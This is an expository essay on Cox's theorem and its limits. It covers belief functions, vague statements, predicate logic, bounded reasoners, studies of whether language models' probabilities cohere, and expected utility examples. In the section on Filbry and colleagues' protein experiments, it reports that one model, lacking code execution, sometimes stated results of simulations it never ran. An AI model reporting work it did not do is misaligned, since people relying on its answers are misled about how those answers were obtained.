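Breaking the axioms also carries a penalty that doesn't involve bets if each credence is scored by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Weisberg reports de Finetti's proof that, on this measure, any credences that break the axioms are further from the truth than some that obey them, whatever the truth is. The reasoner who stores squares holds 0.25 for A and 0.25 for not-A, for a total error of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Holding 0.5 for each gives a total error of 0.5. But the result depends on squaring the distance, since both pairs of credences score 1 if the error is the plain distance. The argument also treats the stored numbers as estimates of the truth, while Cox's requirements leave the scale open.

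### Two prices for rain

Suppose an agent will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and will sell one for 60 cents or more. Between those prices it does neither. The prices alone don't show that it lacks a single credence, since a trader with a credence of exactly 0.5 might set them to make a profit. But suppose the agent also can't say whether rain is more or less plausible than a win on a wheel with a 45% chance of winning, or than a win on one with a 55% chance. It doesn't find rain exactly as plausible as both wins, because it finds the second win more plausible than the first. It has no single number for rain, so it breaks Cox's requirement that a real number represent each plausibility.

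Can anyone make a Dutch book against it? The worst prices it will accept are 40 cents when buying and 60 cents when selling. If it buys *a* tickets and sells *b* at those prices, its gains in dollars are

0.6a − 0.4b if it rains, and

0.6b − 0.4a if it doesn't.

These add up to 0.2(a + b), which is positive whenever the agent trades, so they can't both be losses. Tickets on dry weather don't help the bookmaker, because buying one for 40 cents has the same effect as selling a rain ticket for 60.

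Norton's *Why Not Bayes* describes a theory that the statistician Peter Walley built on agents of this kind. The agent's highest buying price is its "lower probability", and its lowest selling price is its "upper probability". Walley thought that an agent with little information ought to leave a gap between them. Weisberg gives the example of snow in Toronto in February. He would put the probability of snow tomorrow above 0.05 and no higher than 0.5, and he may have no reason to be more precise.

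Having two prices does carry a risk. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket on rain for 45 cents and a ticket on dry weather for 45 cents. If it considers each offer alone, it declines both, which is a dominated strategy because buying both would earn a certain profit of 10 cents. The agent can avoid this by noticing that the pair costs 90 cents and is certain to pay $1. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 in rain would buy both tickets without having to notice this, which is convenient. But the agent's mistake, if it makes one, is to judge the offers in isolation, and the gap between its prices doesn't force it to do that.

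### One number or two?

Jaynes used a single number mainly because his robot must store plausibilities in some physical quantity. Norton replies that a robot can compute with many kinds of magnitudes and relational structures. It could store two voltages for rain, one for each price. Jaynes also argued in an appendix that real numbers can represent plausibilities if there are finitely many propositions and a transitive ranking covers them all. But the rain agent lacks such a ranking. Norton notes that the economist John Maynard Keynes took incomparable degrees of support seriously in 1921.

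In the comments on Bayesium Analytics' *probability theory does not extend logic*, a reader argues that the restriction to one number undermines Jaynes's whole reading of the theorem. Van Horn answers that his newer theorem derives the single number from properties of ordinary logic. The newer theorem does this, but only for a reasoner who can write down all its information as formulas. An agent whose evidence about rain is a vague memory of past autumns may be unable to do that.

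A different defence of single numbers appeals to practice. David Chapman, who has worked in AI and is one of Jaynes's harshest critics, writes in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his site Meaningness, that systems with ranges of probability seem to have few or no successful applications. He thinks they also fail where probability theory fails, and add complexity. He says he has no expertise in the area and is going by casual reading, so this is weak evidence, but it is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what a reasoner loses by using two numbers.

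The requirement about "not" leads to the same dispute. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the evidence may support neither a proposition nor its denial. The report from Fred, who is careless 20% of the time, gives "slippery" a belief of 0.8 but "not slippery" a belief of 0. If eight of the ten balls in an urn are black, the belief that you will draw a black ball is also 0.8, but the belief that you won't is 0.2. Dempster-Shafer theory therefore breaks the requirement, because no function S can turn 0.8 into both 0 and 0.2.

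Van Horn defended the requirement on a mailing list in 1999. Exactly one of A and not-A is true, he argued, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. Raising belief in A while leaving belief in not-A alone would make sense only if both could be true at once. A defender of belief functions replied with a patient who has a cough:

| | Before learning of the cough | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in lung cancer | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
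| Belief in no lung cancer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Uncommitted belief | 0.049999 | 0.04999 |
| "Plausibility" of no lung cancer (belief plus uncommitted belief) | 0.999999 | 0.99999 |

Belief in lung cancer rises tenfold, and belief in its absence does not change. These numbers do not imply that the patient might both have and not have cancer. The cough counts against "no lung cancer", but this effect appears in the last row, not the second, so the two numbers together satisfy Van Horn's principle even though neither works as he wanted. Van Horn later wrote that Cox assumes one number per proposition and Dempster-Shafer theory uses two, so the two sides mean different things by "belief".

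Users of belief functions therefore break Cox's requirement without contradicting logic, though this doesn't show that they reason well. For evidence that is too complicated or confusing to take in as a whole, Shafer recommends in *Constructive Probability* dividing it into parts that seem independent, judging each part separately, and combining the judgements by formal rules. This gives a reason to doubt Cox's starting point, the plausibility of A on all the information X, because for Shafer that number may not exist until someone constructs it.

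In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl maintains that belief functions have basic difficulties with representing incomplete knowledge, updating beliefs and pooling evidence. He wanted them studied extensively before anyone relied on them. If he is right, people who use belief functions are making a mistake, but the evidence for this is how belief functions handle those tasks, not Cox's theorem.

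### Vague statements

Mark Colyvan, a philosopher of mathematics, examined the theorem's logical assumptions in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) and concluded that it doesn't support the claim that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. According to Vukutu's blog post *Limits of Bayesianism* (2011), which discusses Colyvan's paper, the claim depends on the law of excluded middle, the principle that "A or not-A" is always true.

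The proof uses classical logic to justify the equation S(S(x)) = x. In intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle, "not not-A" can be weaker than A, so that justification fails. Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* defines a class of probability functions for any logic. In the intuitionistic version, credences in A and not-A can add up to less than 1, because a reasoner need not be certain of "A or not-A".

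The most familiar doubts about excluded middle concern vague statements. Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* discusses Colyvan's view using the question of how probable it is that a man who is 178 cm tall is tall. We already know his height, so no measurement could settle the question. If we didn't know his height, we could sensibly ask how probable it is that he is over 180 cm, because he either is or isn't.

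Jaynes restricted his robot from the start to propositions that are definitely true or false, so Colyvan's point doesn't refute the theorem. It does limit the claim that an ideal agent must be Bayesian. To show that a reasoner who breaks the rule for "not" on borderline cases is mistaken, one would first have to show that classical logic applies to those cases, or that an ideal agent would replace every vague statement with a precise one. Statements about height are easy to make precise, but people also have uncertain beliefs about whether a policy is fair or a patient is recovering, and those are harder to make precise.

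### Does probability extend all of logic?

Chapman's main objection is that Cox extended only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which doesn't represent the structure inside a simple proposition. It represents "All men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three separate letters, so the third doesn't follow from the other two. Predicate logic does represent that structure, using "for all", "there is", and relations such as "y is the father of x". Chapman says that mathematicians and philosophers normally mean predicate logic when they say "logic", so Jaynes was wrong to describe probability theory as extended logic without qualification.

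Chapman tests this with the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose a DNA study gives a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father, 0.99 that Harold is, and only 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Deciding how the general belief should change requires reasoning from specific cases to generalities, which Chapman says is outside the scope of probability theory.

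In fact we can calculate an answer from his numbers. Edward has two fathers unless Arthur isn't his father, Harold isn't his father, or Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Each of these has a probability of 0.01, so the probability that at least one is true is no more than 0.03. If Edward is a vertebrate, the general claim implies by predicate logic that he doesn't have two fathers, so by probability theory the claim's probability is also no more than 0.03.

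One LessWrong contributor generalised this. In a finite world whose members we can list, "for all" is a long "and", and "there is" is a long "or". Another contributor imagined ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white. That gives 2²⁰ (about a million) possible worlds, and assigning a probability to each world fixes the probability of every sentence about the birds' colours. The first contributor also pointed out that we can never work out how much the probability of "A and B" has risen from how much the probability of A has risen. If this is a failure to extend logic, it affects propositional logic too. *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a direct answer to Chapman, treats "every vertebrate has one father" as a model to be compared with other models.

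Infinite worlds are harder. If there are infinitely many ravens, Cox's rules imply only that "all ravens are black" is no more probable than "the first n ravens are black", for any n. Terenin and Draper derived an infinite sum rule that sets the probability of "all ravens are black" to the limit of those probabilities as n grows, but that limit may be zero. If each raven is black with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that the first thousand are all black is about 0.00004, and the limit is zero. Seeing more black ravens could then never raise it. A reasoner can avoid this by starting with probabilities that let each raven count as evidence about the rest, but Cox's rules don't determine which starting probabilities to use.

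In *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, Van Horn (2017) concedes that probability doesn't extend predicate logic and that Jaynes failed to identify the logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, predicate logic is for building models of the world, and probability is for reasoning about which model is right. Chapman thinks that combining the two freely, as in "it is 0.8 probable that every snark has a 0.4 probability of being a boojum", is still a hard problem, and that only restricted systems of this kind exist.

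His objection counts against the claim that obeying the rules of probability is enough for reasoning well, not against the weaker claim that breaking the product rule is a mistake. An agent could satisfy all of Cox's requirements and still be unable to work out that a claim about all vertebrates applies to Edward.

### Are the requirements the conclusion in disguise?

Norton thinks every proof of this kind must fail, because the premises of a valid argument, taken together, are at least as strong as its conclusion. Anyone who doubts that beliefs must be probabilities should therefore doubt the premises too, and any further argument for those premises will need premises of its own. He says we would do better to assume probability outright.

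He is right that Paris's premises are together stronger than the conclusion. A reasoner who considers only one throw of a die has plausibilities that are already probabilities, yet fails the density requirement. But people can still learn from a proof whose premises are stronger than its conclusion. Someone may already score every proposition with a single number, and reject any rule that gives two answers to the same question, without having noticed that these commitments lead towards the sum and product rules.

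The defence of Cox is that each requirement is weaker than the rules they yield together. The requirement about "not", for example, allows many rules besides 1 − x until the requirement about "and" eliminates them. But Weisberg doubts that any premises could be more obvious than additivity, the axiom that when two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. He may be right about people who find additivity obvious, but they don't need the theorem. Supporters of belief functions reject additivity and the requirement about "not" for the same reason, so Norton's complaint applies well to them. The theorem is most useful to people who haven't yet decided whether to accept additivity.

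Norton also describes a state of belief that he considers correct but no probability function can represent. A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread belief evenly over that ratio, the probability that there is less wine than water is 1/3. But the ratio of water to wine is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread belief evenly over that ratio instead, the probability is 2/3. Norton's solution is to give equal support to every proposition that the information leaves open. The three-grade reasoner begins the same way, assigning 1/2 to every undecided proposition.

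Norton accepts that a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against someone who bet on this basis. He says the irrationality would lie in accepting the bets, not in the beliefs. That is a fair answer about bets, which one can refuse, but it doesn't help with choosing between free tickets. Suppose one ticket wins a prize if the ratio of wine to water is between 1 and 2, and the other wins the same prize if it is between 1 and 1.5. The wider ticket wins whenever the narrower one does, and sometimes when it doesn't. Equal support gives no reason to prefer the wider ticket, so a reasoner guided by support alone might take the narrower one. We can see that this would be a mistake by comparing the tickets outcome by outcome, without Cox's theorem. The agent with two prices for rain can avoid this mistake, because an agent can leave a gap between its prices and still rank the wider ticket above the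 narrower one.

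## What does the theorem require of agents that learn and have limited computing power?

Cox's theorem leaves open most of how an agent should choose its starting credences and revise them when it learns something new, often without time to finish the exact calculation. This is true even if the agent accepts all of Cox's requirements and already uses the scale on which the product and sum rules hold.

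### The same axioms before and after

An agent might have credence 0.5 in E, and credence in H of 0.8 given E and 0.4 given not-E, so its overall credence in H is 0.6. If it then learns only E and its credence in H drops to 0.5, it has become less confident in H after learning something it had counted as evidence for H. Its credences still obey the axioms both before and after it learns E.

Jaynes's robot could not do this, because its plausibilities depend on its information in a fixed way. For other agents, something besides Cox's requirements must explain why moving to 0.5 is a mistake.

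A betting argument can supply a reason to update by conditioning. Suppose a bookmaker who knows the agent's habits sells it an 80p ticket that pays £1 if H is true and is refunded if E doesn't happen. They also agree a side bet in which the agent wins 15p if E happens and loses 15p if it doesn't, which is fair if the agent's credence in E is 0.5. If E happens, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at the agent's new price of 50p, so the agent loses 30p on the ticket, wins 15p on the side bet and is 15p down. If E doesn't happen, the agent gets its refund but loses 15p on the side bet. But the bookmaker has to know beforehand whether the agent's price will rise or fall, and the argument needs the same assumption about credences and prices as any other Dutch book.

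Some writers require credences to be probabilities but don't require agents to conditionalize. *Radical Probabilism*, a LessWrong essay on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, presents his view as a generalisation of orthodox Bayesianism. Conditionalizing on E is a rule for agents who have become certain of E, and Jeffrey was uncomfortable with becoming 100% certain of anything. Suppose a glimpse in poor light only raises an agent's credence in E from 0.5 to 0.9. If its credences in H given E (0.8) and given not-E (0.4) stay the same, its new credence in H is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Keeping those conditional credences fixed is again an assumption about how beliefs change, which Cox's axioms don't contain.

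### Priests and babies

Davis points out that the axioms put "almost no constraint on belief update", even for an agent that always conditionalizes. With six pieces of evidence, there are 64 combinations an agent might have, including none, so a conclusion X has 64 conditional probabilities. Any 64 numbers strictly between 0 and 1 are consistent with the axioms. For example, an agent can give X a probability of 0.1, raise it to 0.9 given A, and return it to 0.1 given A and B, provided its initial probability for A is no more than 1/9.

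Davis imagines a psychologist who shows a subject photographs of Catholic priests, all of them men, and asks how probable it is that every priest is a man. The subject answers 0.1 before the first photograph, 0.9 after one and after two, and 0.1 after three. Bayes's theorem gives exactly these answers, irrational as they look, if the subject believes that the photographs will show only men in any case, but that their number depends on whether all priests are men. In this example, the subject believes that if some priests are women, there is an 80/81 chance that the psychologist will show no photographs and a 1/81 chance of at least three. If all priests are men, the subject expects exactly two photographs with probability 80/81 and at least three with probability 1/81. The first photograph therefore multiplies the odds that all priests are men by 81, from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1, and the third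 returns them to 1 to 9.

More ordinary priors can also disagree sharply. One subject starts with a probability of 0.1 that all priests are men and 0.1 that all are women, and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs of men, the probability that all 400,000 priests are men is about

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8/12) = 0.6.

Another subject treats each priest's sex as a separate toss of a fair coin. After eleven photographs, this subject assigns a probability of 1 in 2³⁹⁹⁹⁸⁹ to the remaining 399,989 priests all being men, because under this prior the photographs carry no information about anyone else. The prior is absurd for priests but about right for the babies born in Brazil last year.

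Both subjects obey the axioms and conditionalize. Davis thinks that using the priests' prior for babies, or the babies' prior for priests, would be far more irrational than rating "A and B" as more probable than A, although only the second error breaks the axioms. Cheeseman's remedy is maximum entropy, which gives the coin-toss prior if the unknowns are the sexes of the individual priests.

An agent can also meet the theorem's requirements and be badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 90% probable happen about 90% of the time. Suppose a forecaster treats each day as an independent event with a 90% chance of rain, in a town where it rains on one day in ten. The forecaster is practically certain in advance that about 90% of days will be wet, and no run of dry days will change its forecast for tomorrow. According to *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, every Bayesian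 expects to be well calibrated, including those whose forecasts are horribly wrong.

Cox's axioms allow this forecaster's prior, but they also allow a slightly different one that would correct its error. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the daily chance of rain is 0.1. A dry day is nine times as probable on that hypothesis as on the alternative, so the odds against it start at 99 to 1 and drop to 11 to 1 after one dry day and about 1.2 to 1 after two. After the third, the forecaster favours the true hypothesis.

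### How far does the comparison with a heat engine go?

Yudkowsky's claim about approximations in *Beautiful Probability* relies heavily on a comparison with the Carnot engine. An ideal engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin converts half the heat it absorbs into work. If a real engine between those temperatures manages 30%, its engineer knows that its efficiency can rise by at most 20 percentage points, and can look for losses from friction and leaks. The limit applies even if the builder has never heard of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can calculate the flow of air over a 747 atom by atom, but the aircraft still consists of atoms. He thinks a method that needs little computing may work excellently nearly all the time, but can beat the exact calculation only by using knowledge that the calculation left out, which anyone can then add to the prior.

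We can measure how close an approximation comes to the Bayesian forecast and how much expected error it adds. Suppose we score a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth. An agent with credence 0.8 in H expects an error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 if it forecasts 0.8, and 0.25 if it forecasts 0.5. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the distance between the two forecasts. In general, the added error is the square of the distance between the agent's credence and its forecast. Measuring approximations this way requires a prior, a scoring rule, and the probability of the evidence on each hypothesis, none of which Cox's theorem supplies.

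The agent also calculates its expected error from its own credences, so a low expected error doesn't guarantee a low actual error. For example, an exact calculation from the coin-toss prior would do much worse at predicting the sex of priests than the crude rule "after a dozen men, bet that they are all men". Yudkowsky would answer that the crude rule contains knowledge about priests, and he would probably be right. But then we have to compare each successful rule with a different ideal Bayesian, one that shares the rule's knowledge, whereas the Carnot limit is the same for every engine running between the same two temperatures.

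Looking for the Bayesian structure in a method can still be useful. A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* describes working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker. The program combined a prior with evidence, though nobody there knew this any longer. Two exponents should have been equal, but programmers had fitted them to data and got different values. The commenter traced the mismatch to a test set that overlapped with the training data, and fixing this improved the program. It was still not exactly Bayesian, because the exponents were now equal to each other but not to 1. This is one person's anecdote, but it shows how knowing the ideal might help an engineer.

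### When the exact calculation takes too long

Unlike the Carnot limit, which an engineer can calculate easily, the ideal Bayesian answer is often much harder to find than a good approximation to it. Cox's requirements make no allowance for this difficulty. For example, the rules and printed numbers of a sudoku determine every square, so given that information, "the top left square is a 7" must be either certain or impossible. Yet someone halfway through the puzzle may sensibly give it a plausibility of 0.5.

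Relaxing the requirement to cover only statements whose equivalence is easy to see, such as A and "not not-A", achieves less than it seems to. A long proof that two statements are equivalent is a chain of easy steps. An agent that has a plausibility for every statement in the chain, and gives equal plausibilities to the two statements each step connects, must therefore give the first and last statements the same plausibility. Real reasoners avoid this because they never consider most of the statements in between.

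The number of credences is also a problem. Davis notes that a full probabilistic model of k propositions can need 2ᵏ − 1 separate numbers, which for thirty propositions is over a billion. In his example of the ten-question job test, Bob, who believes in Bayesian networks, builds a model with 1,024 numbers, one for each pattern of answers, and needs about a million records to estimate them. Alice does the same job with a one-line rule about the pass mark. Useful probabilistic models use far fewer numbers, usually by assuming that many propositions are independent. Cox's theorem implies only that some probabilistic model will fit, and gives no reason to expect that one of these smaller models will.

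In *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt grants that the best procedure for making decisions may be Bayesian, but says that the best one an agent can run in reasonable time could easily be something else. For some popular models, such as one that sorts documents by topic, the Bayesian calculation is NP-hard even if an approximate answer will do, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Approximating the Bayesian ideal may therefore be no easier for an agent than computing it exactly.

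One of his examples is a problem with many unknown quantities, nearly all of them zero, and fewer measurements than unknowns. If ten of a thousand unknowns are not zero, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. A Bayesian who took the problem literally would have to weigh them all. But a standard optimisation method finds the right set quickly and with high probability, without searching through them.

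Steinhardt's later essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), goes further by describing guarantees that need no prior. For example, someone might bet on horses after seeing how a billion other people have bet. The bettor gives each of these people a weight, splits the stake in proportion to the weights, and after every race shrinks the weights of those who did badly. If the loss on a race is always between 0 and 1, then by a standard result the bettor can keep their total loss over T races within √(T ln N / 2) of the loss of the best of the N people, even if an enemy is fixing the races. For a billion people and 10,000 races, that is a gap of about 322, or 0.03 per race.

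Yudkowsky replied that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He was happy to use the same optimisation method on the problem with many zeros, and pointed out that he could still calculate how well any proposed solution fitted the data. Steinhardt's own material partly supports him. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the strategy that achieves the guarantee is ordinary Bayesian updating, though other kinds of loss lead to other strategies. And one ad hoc recipe for predicting the next word of a text turned out to be very similar to approximate inference in an elaborate Bayesian model, although Steinhardt suspects that the recipe was much easier to find than the model.

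Even if every working method has a Bayesian explanation, a designer needs something like the bound on the horse bets to decide whether a method is good enough. That bound gives the worst possible shortfall and how it shrinks with more races, and it comes from analysing the particular method. Cox's requirements don't determine whether a shortfall of 0.03 per race is too much.

In *Against strong bayesianism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that "more Bayesian" has a clear meaning for a limited reasoner. His character Alice tries to follow the advice to be more Bayesian literally, but each change she considers would make her resemble the ideal in one respect and reason worse overall. She proposes to ignore what she has already seen, because an ideal Bayesian doesn't update on old evidence. She wonders whether to spend time on hypotheses about evil demons, because an ideal Bayesian considers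 every hypothesis. She also wonders whether to calculate her credences to more decimal places and stop testing her predictions. Her friend Bob, a Bayesian, has to talk her out of each idea by appealing to common sense or limited time.

Ngo concludes that good advice, such as starting from base rates and updating often, would be better justified if each piece had to be defended on its own merits. A commenter answers that reading a book on optics won't improve anyone's eyesight, but someone who knows optics can sometimes work out that a line that looks bent is really straight. That seems a fair defence of learning the theory, but it depends on people knowing how their own reasoning is distorted, and Cox's theorem doesn't distinguish one violation from another.

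### Do language models' probabilities obey the axioms?

A language model can't be expected to meet Cox's requirements exactly, so experimenters have to measure how far it falls short, using measures that don't come from the theorem. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the guaranteed loss that a bookmaker could impose on the model, a measure based on de Finetti's result about bets. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates credences from a model's internal states and calculates how much they would have to change to become coherent. It finds that the credences are rarely exactly coherent, but that modest changes are generally enough to make them so.

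Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models reach the same probability by two routes. In one of his problems, newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. A model has to say how probable the closure is. In separate conversations, it also has to say how probable it is that one paper, the *Gazette*, is a careful source, and how probable the closure is if the *Gazette* is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together:

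0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Here 0.258 is the probability that the *Gazette* is careful, and 0.307 is the probability of closure. Potash gave seven models 1,590 prompts each and compared each direct answer with the one that the model's other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the gaps in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

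| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists when the wording changes | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average because its formula gives extra weight to large gaps. The estimates are rough because they rest on 83 cases. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's is mostly noise, which averaging repeated answers would reduce. More reasoning didn't bring more coherence, either across models or when Potash compared different wordings of the same question.

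Less coherent answers tended to be less accurate. Within each model, direct answers with large gaps were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small ones. Some of this is inevitable, because when two answers to the same question disagree, at least one is wrong. But replacing the direct answer with the implied one would have brought it closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so checking answers against the axioms can detect an error without identifying which number to change.

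A language model's probabilities can be much less consistent across separate chats than within one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book. They found Dutch books more than half the time for nearly every combination of model and axiom when they asked about each event in a new chat. When they asked within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Cox's requirements apply to plausibilities that one reasoner holds together, and it isn't obvious that separate chats, with no shared record of beliefs, count as one reasoner. Someone who relies on answers from different chats still faces the inconsistency.

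Other experiments test updating. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) read credences from the probabilities that models assign to the next words. For example, they measured how far the remark "I prefer reading social observers" shifted a model's credence from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, and compared this with the shift that Bayes' theorem implies, given how probable the model found the remark coming from an admirer of each. Across 6,460 cases, the correlation between actual and implied shifts rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion parameters.

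A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still score a perfect correlation of 1. The models did move too little. The slope relating actual to implied shifts in log-odds was below 0.5 for the largest model in every family, and 0.48 for the large Qwen model. The Qwen model therefore updated much like the agent who multiplies the odds by √k where conditionalization requires k. Imran and colleagues tested only small models without later training, and warn that the probabilities of words may be a poor guide to the beliefs a model acts on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a difference of this kind in games. In early rounds, beliefs estimated from inside a model follow Bayes's rule much better than the beliefs it states, and updating gets worse as the game goes on.

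Filbry and colleagues also compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation. They invented worlds of eight protein classes and six experiments, and gave each model the prior probabilities and the rules that determined how likely each result was. Models that had to answer without reasoning gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact Bayesian. In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came very close to the Bayesian answer. However, the researchers had supplied the prior probabilities and the rules for the evidence, and an agent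 relying only on Cox's theorem would have to find both itself.

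## Does having probabilities make an agent an expected-utility maximiser?

Cox's theorem can supply only the probabilities in expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into three components: a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, a probability function that assigns one to each event, and the rule that options are ranked by their expected utility. Suppose an agent has sensible starting credences, updates them by conditionalization and has unlimited time to calculate. A Bayesian could find no fault with its beliefs, but nobody could tell from those beliefs alone what the agent will do.

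A reasoner that meets Cox's requirements still meets them whatever rule it uses to make choices, because the requirements relate plausibilities to one another and the rule doesn't change any plausibility. So if some rule violates a claim about choice, a reasoner can use that rule and still satisfy all the theorem's premises. The claim therefore can't follow from the theorem.

Cox's rules don't connect how plausible an outcome is to how much the reasoner wants it, even when some of the reasoner's propositions are about actions and outcomes. For example, the rules tie the plausibility of "the audience will enjoy itself if we play outdoors" to the plausibility of its denial, but they don't determine whether the reasoner wants the audience to enjoy itself. Even some alignment writers who favour expected utility accept this.

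### One forecast, five agents

Five agents assign the same probabilities to the weather on the day of a concert: 0.6 to dry weather, 0.3 to showers and 0.1 to a storm. They also agree on how much the audience would enjoy each venue in each kind of weather.

| Venue | Dry (0.6) | Showers (0.3) | Storm (0.1) | Expected enjoyment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 100 | 40 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
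| Marquee | 80 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Hall | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about enjoyment books the park. An agent that guards against the worst case books the hall. It uses the forecast only to find out which kinds of weather are possible, so it would still book the hall if the probability of a storm fell from 0.1 to 0.001. An agent that settles for good enough takes the first venue it finds with an expected enjoyment of at least 60, so it books the marquee if it looks at that first.

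The fourth agent cares about the neighbours' peace as well as the audience's enjoyment, and has no fixed way to weigh one against the other. For peace, it scores the park at 20, the marquee at 25 and the hall at 80, whatever the weather. The park is better for the audience and the hall is better for the neighbours, and the agent doesn't prefer either. If it counted them as exactly equal, a slightly better sound system at the park would make it prefer the park, but it would still have no preference. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of venues it neither ranks one above the other nor counts them equal.

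Agents like this one need a further rule for which options they may choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes several. The economist Robert Aumann's rule permits any option unless the agent definitely prefers another. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits only options that would be best at some exchange rate. The park is best if a point of peace is worth less than about 0.37 points of enjoyment, and the hall is best if it is worth more. The marquee is never best, so Levi's rule forbids it. But it beats the park at some rates and the hall at others, so Aumann's rule permits it. Two agents with the same credences and the same incomplete preferences can therefore differ in which options they may choose, if they follow different rules.

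The fifth agent is a program that prints the forecast and stops. It has credences, if its outputs count as credences, but it has no options to choose between and does not rank the venues.

One booking isn't enough to show that an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, because other utilities might explain it. An expected-utility maximiser would also book the hall if it thought a washed-out concert would be a catastrophe. But no utilities can explain all the third agent's choices. It treats the park and the marquee as equally acceptable and rejects the hall. If it is offered a coin toss between the park and the hall, the expected enjoyment is 61, so it accepts the coin toss as readily as the park. Under expected utility, the coin toss would have to be worth less than the park, because its value would be halfway between the park's and the hall's lower value.

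### The Allais gambles

The third agent might seem merely lazy, but many people depart from expected utility while thinking carefully about probabilities. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this in 1953. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a simplified version of his gambles:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
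- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. There is nothing odd about either choice alone. An expected-utility maximiser needn't value $5 million at five times as much as $1 million, so it could well prefer the sure million. To see whether any utilities fit both choices, we can give nothing a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, since a utility scale has no fixed zero or unit. Let v be the utility of $5 million. Then

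preferring 1A to 1B requires 1 > 0.9v, so v < 10/9, and

preferring 2B to 2A requires 0.45v > 0.5, so v > 10/9.

No number meets both conditions, because the second pair is the same as the first with only a 50% chance of getting to play, and halving both sides of an inequality can't reverse it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the choice depends on whether another $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million. If it would, expected utility favours 1B and 2B; otherwise it favours 1A and 2A.

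The common choices break the rules of expected utility but not those of probability. People who make them can agree that each gamble's chances add up to 100%, and that a 90% chance that depends on first winning a coin toss is a 45% chance overall. Yudkowsky argues that someone could charge them two pennies for flipping a switch back and forth, but his argument depends on premises about choices over time that are not part of Cox's theorem.

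### Weighing the chance of doing better

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for avoiding risk. Consider two people who would each rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second $50 less than the first.

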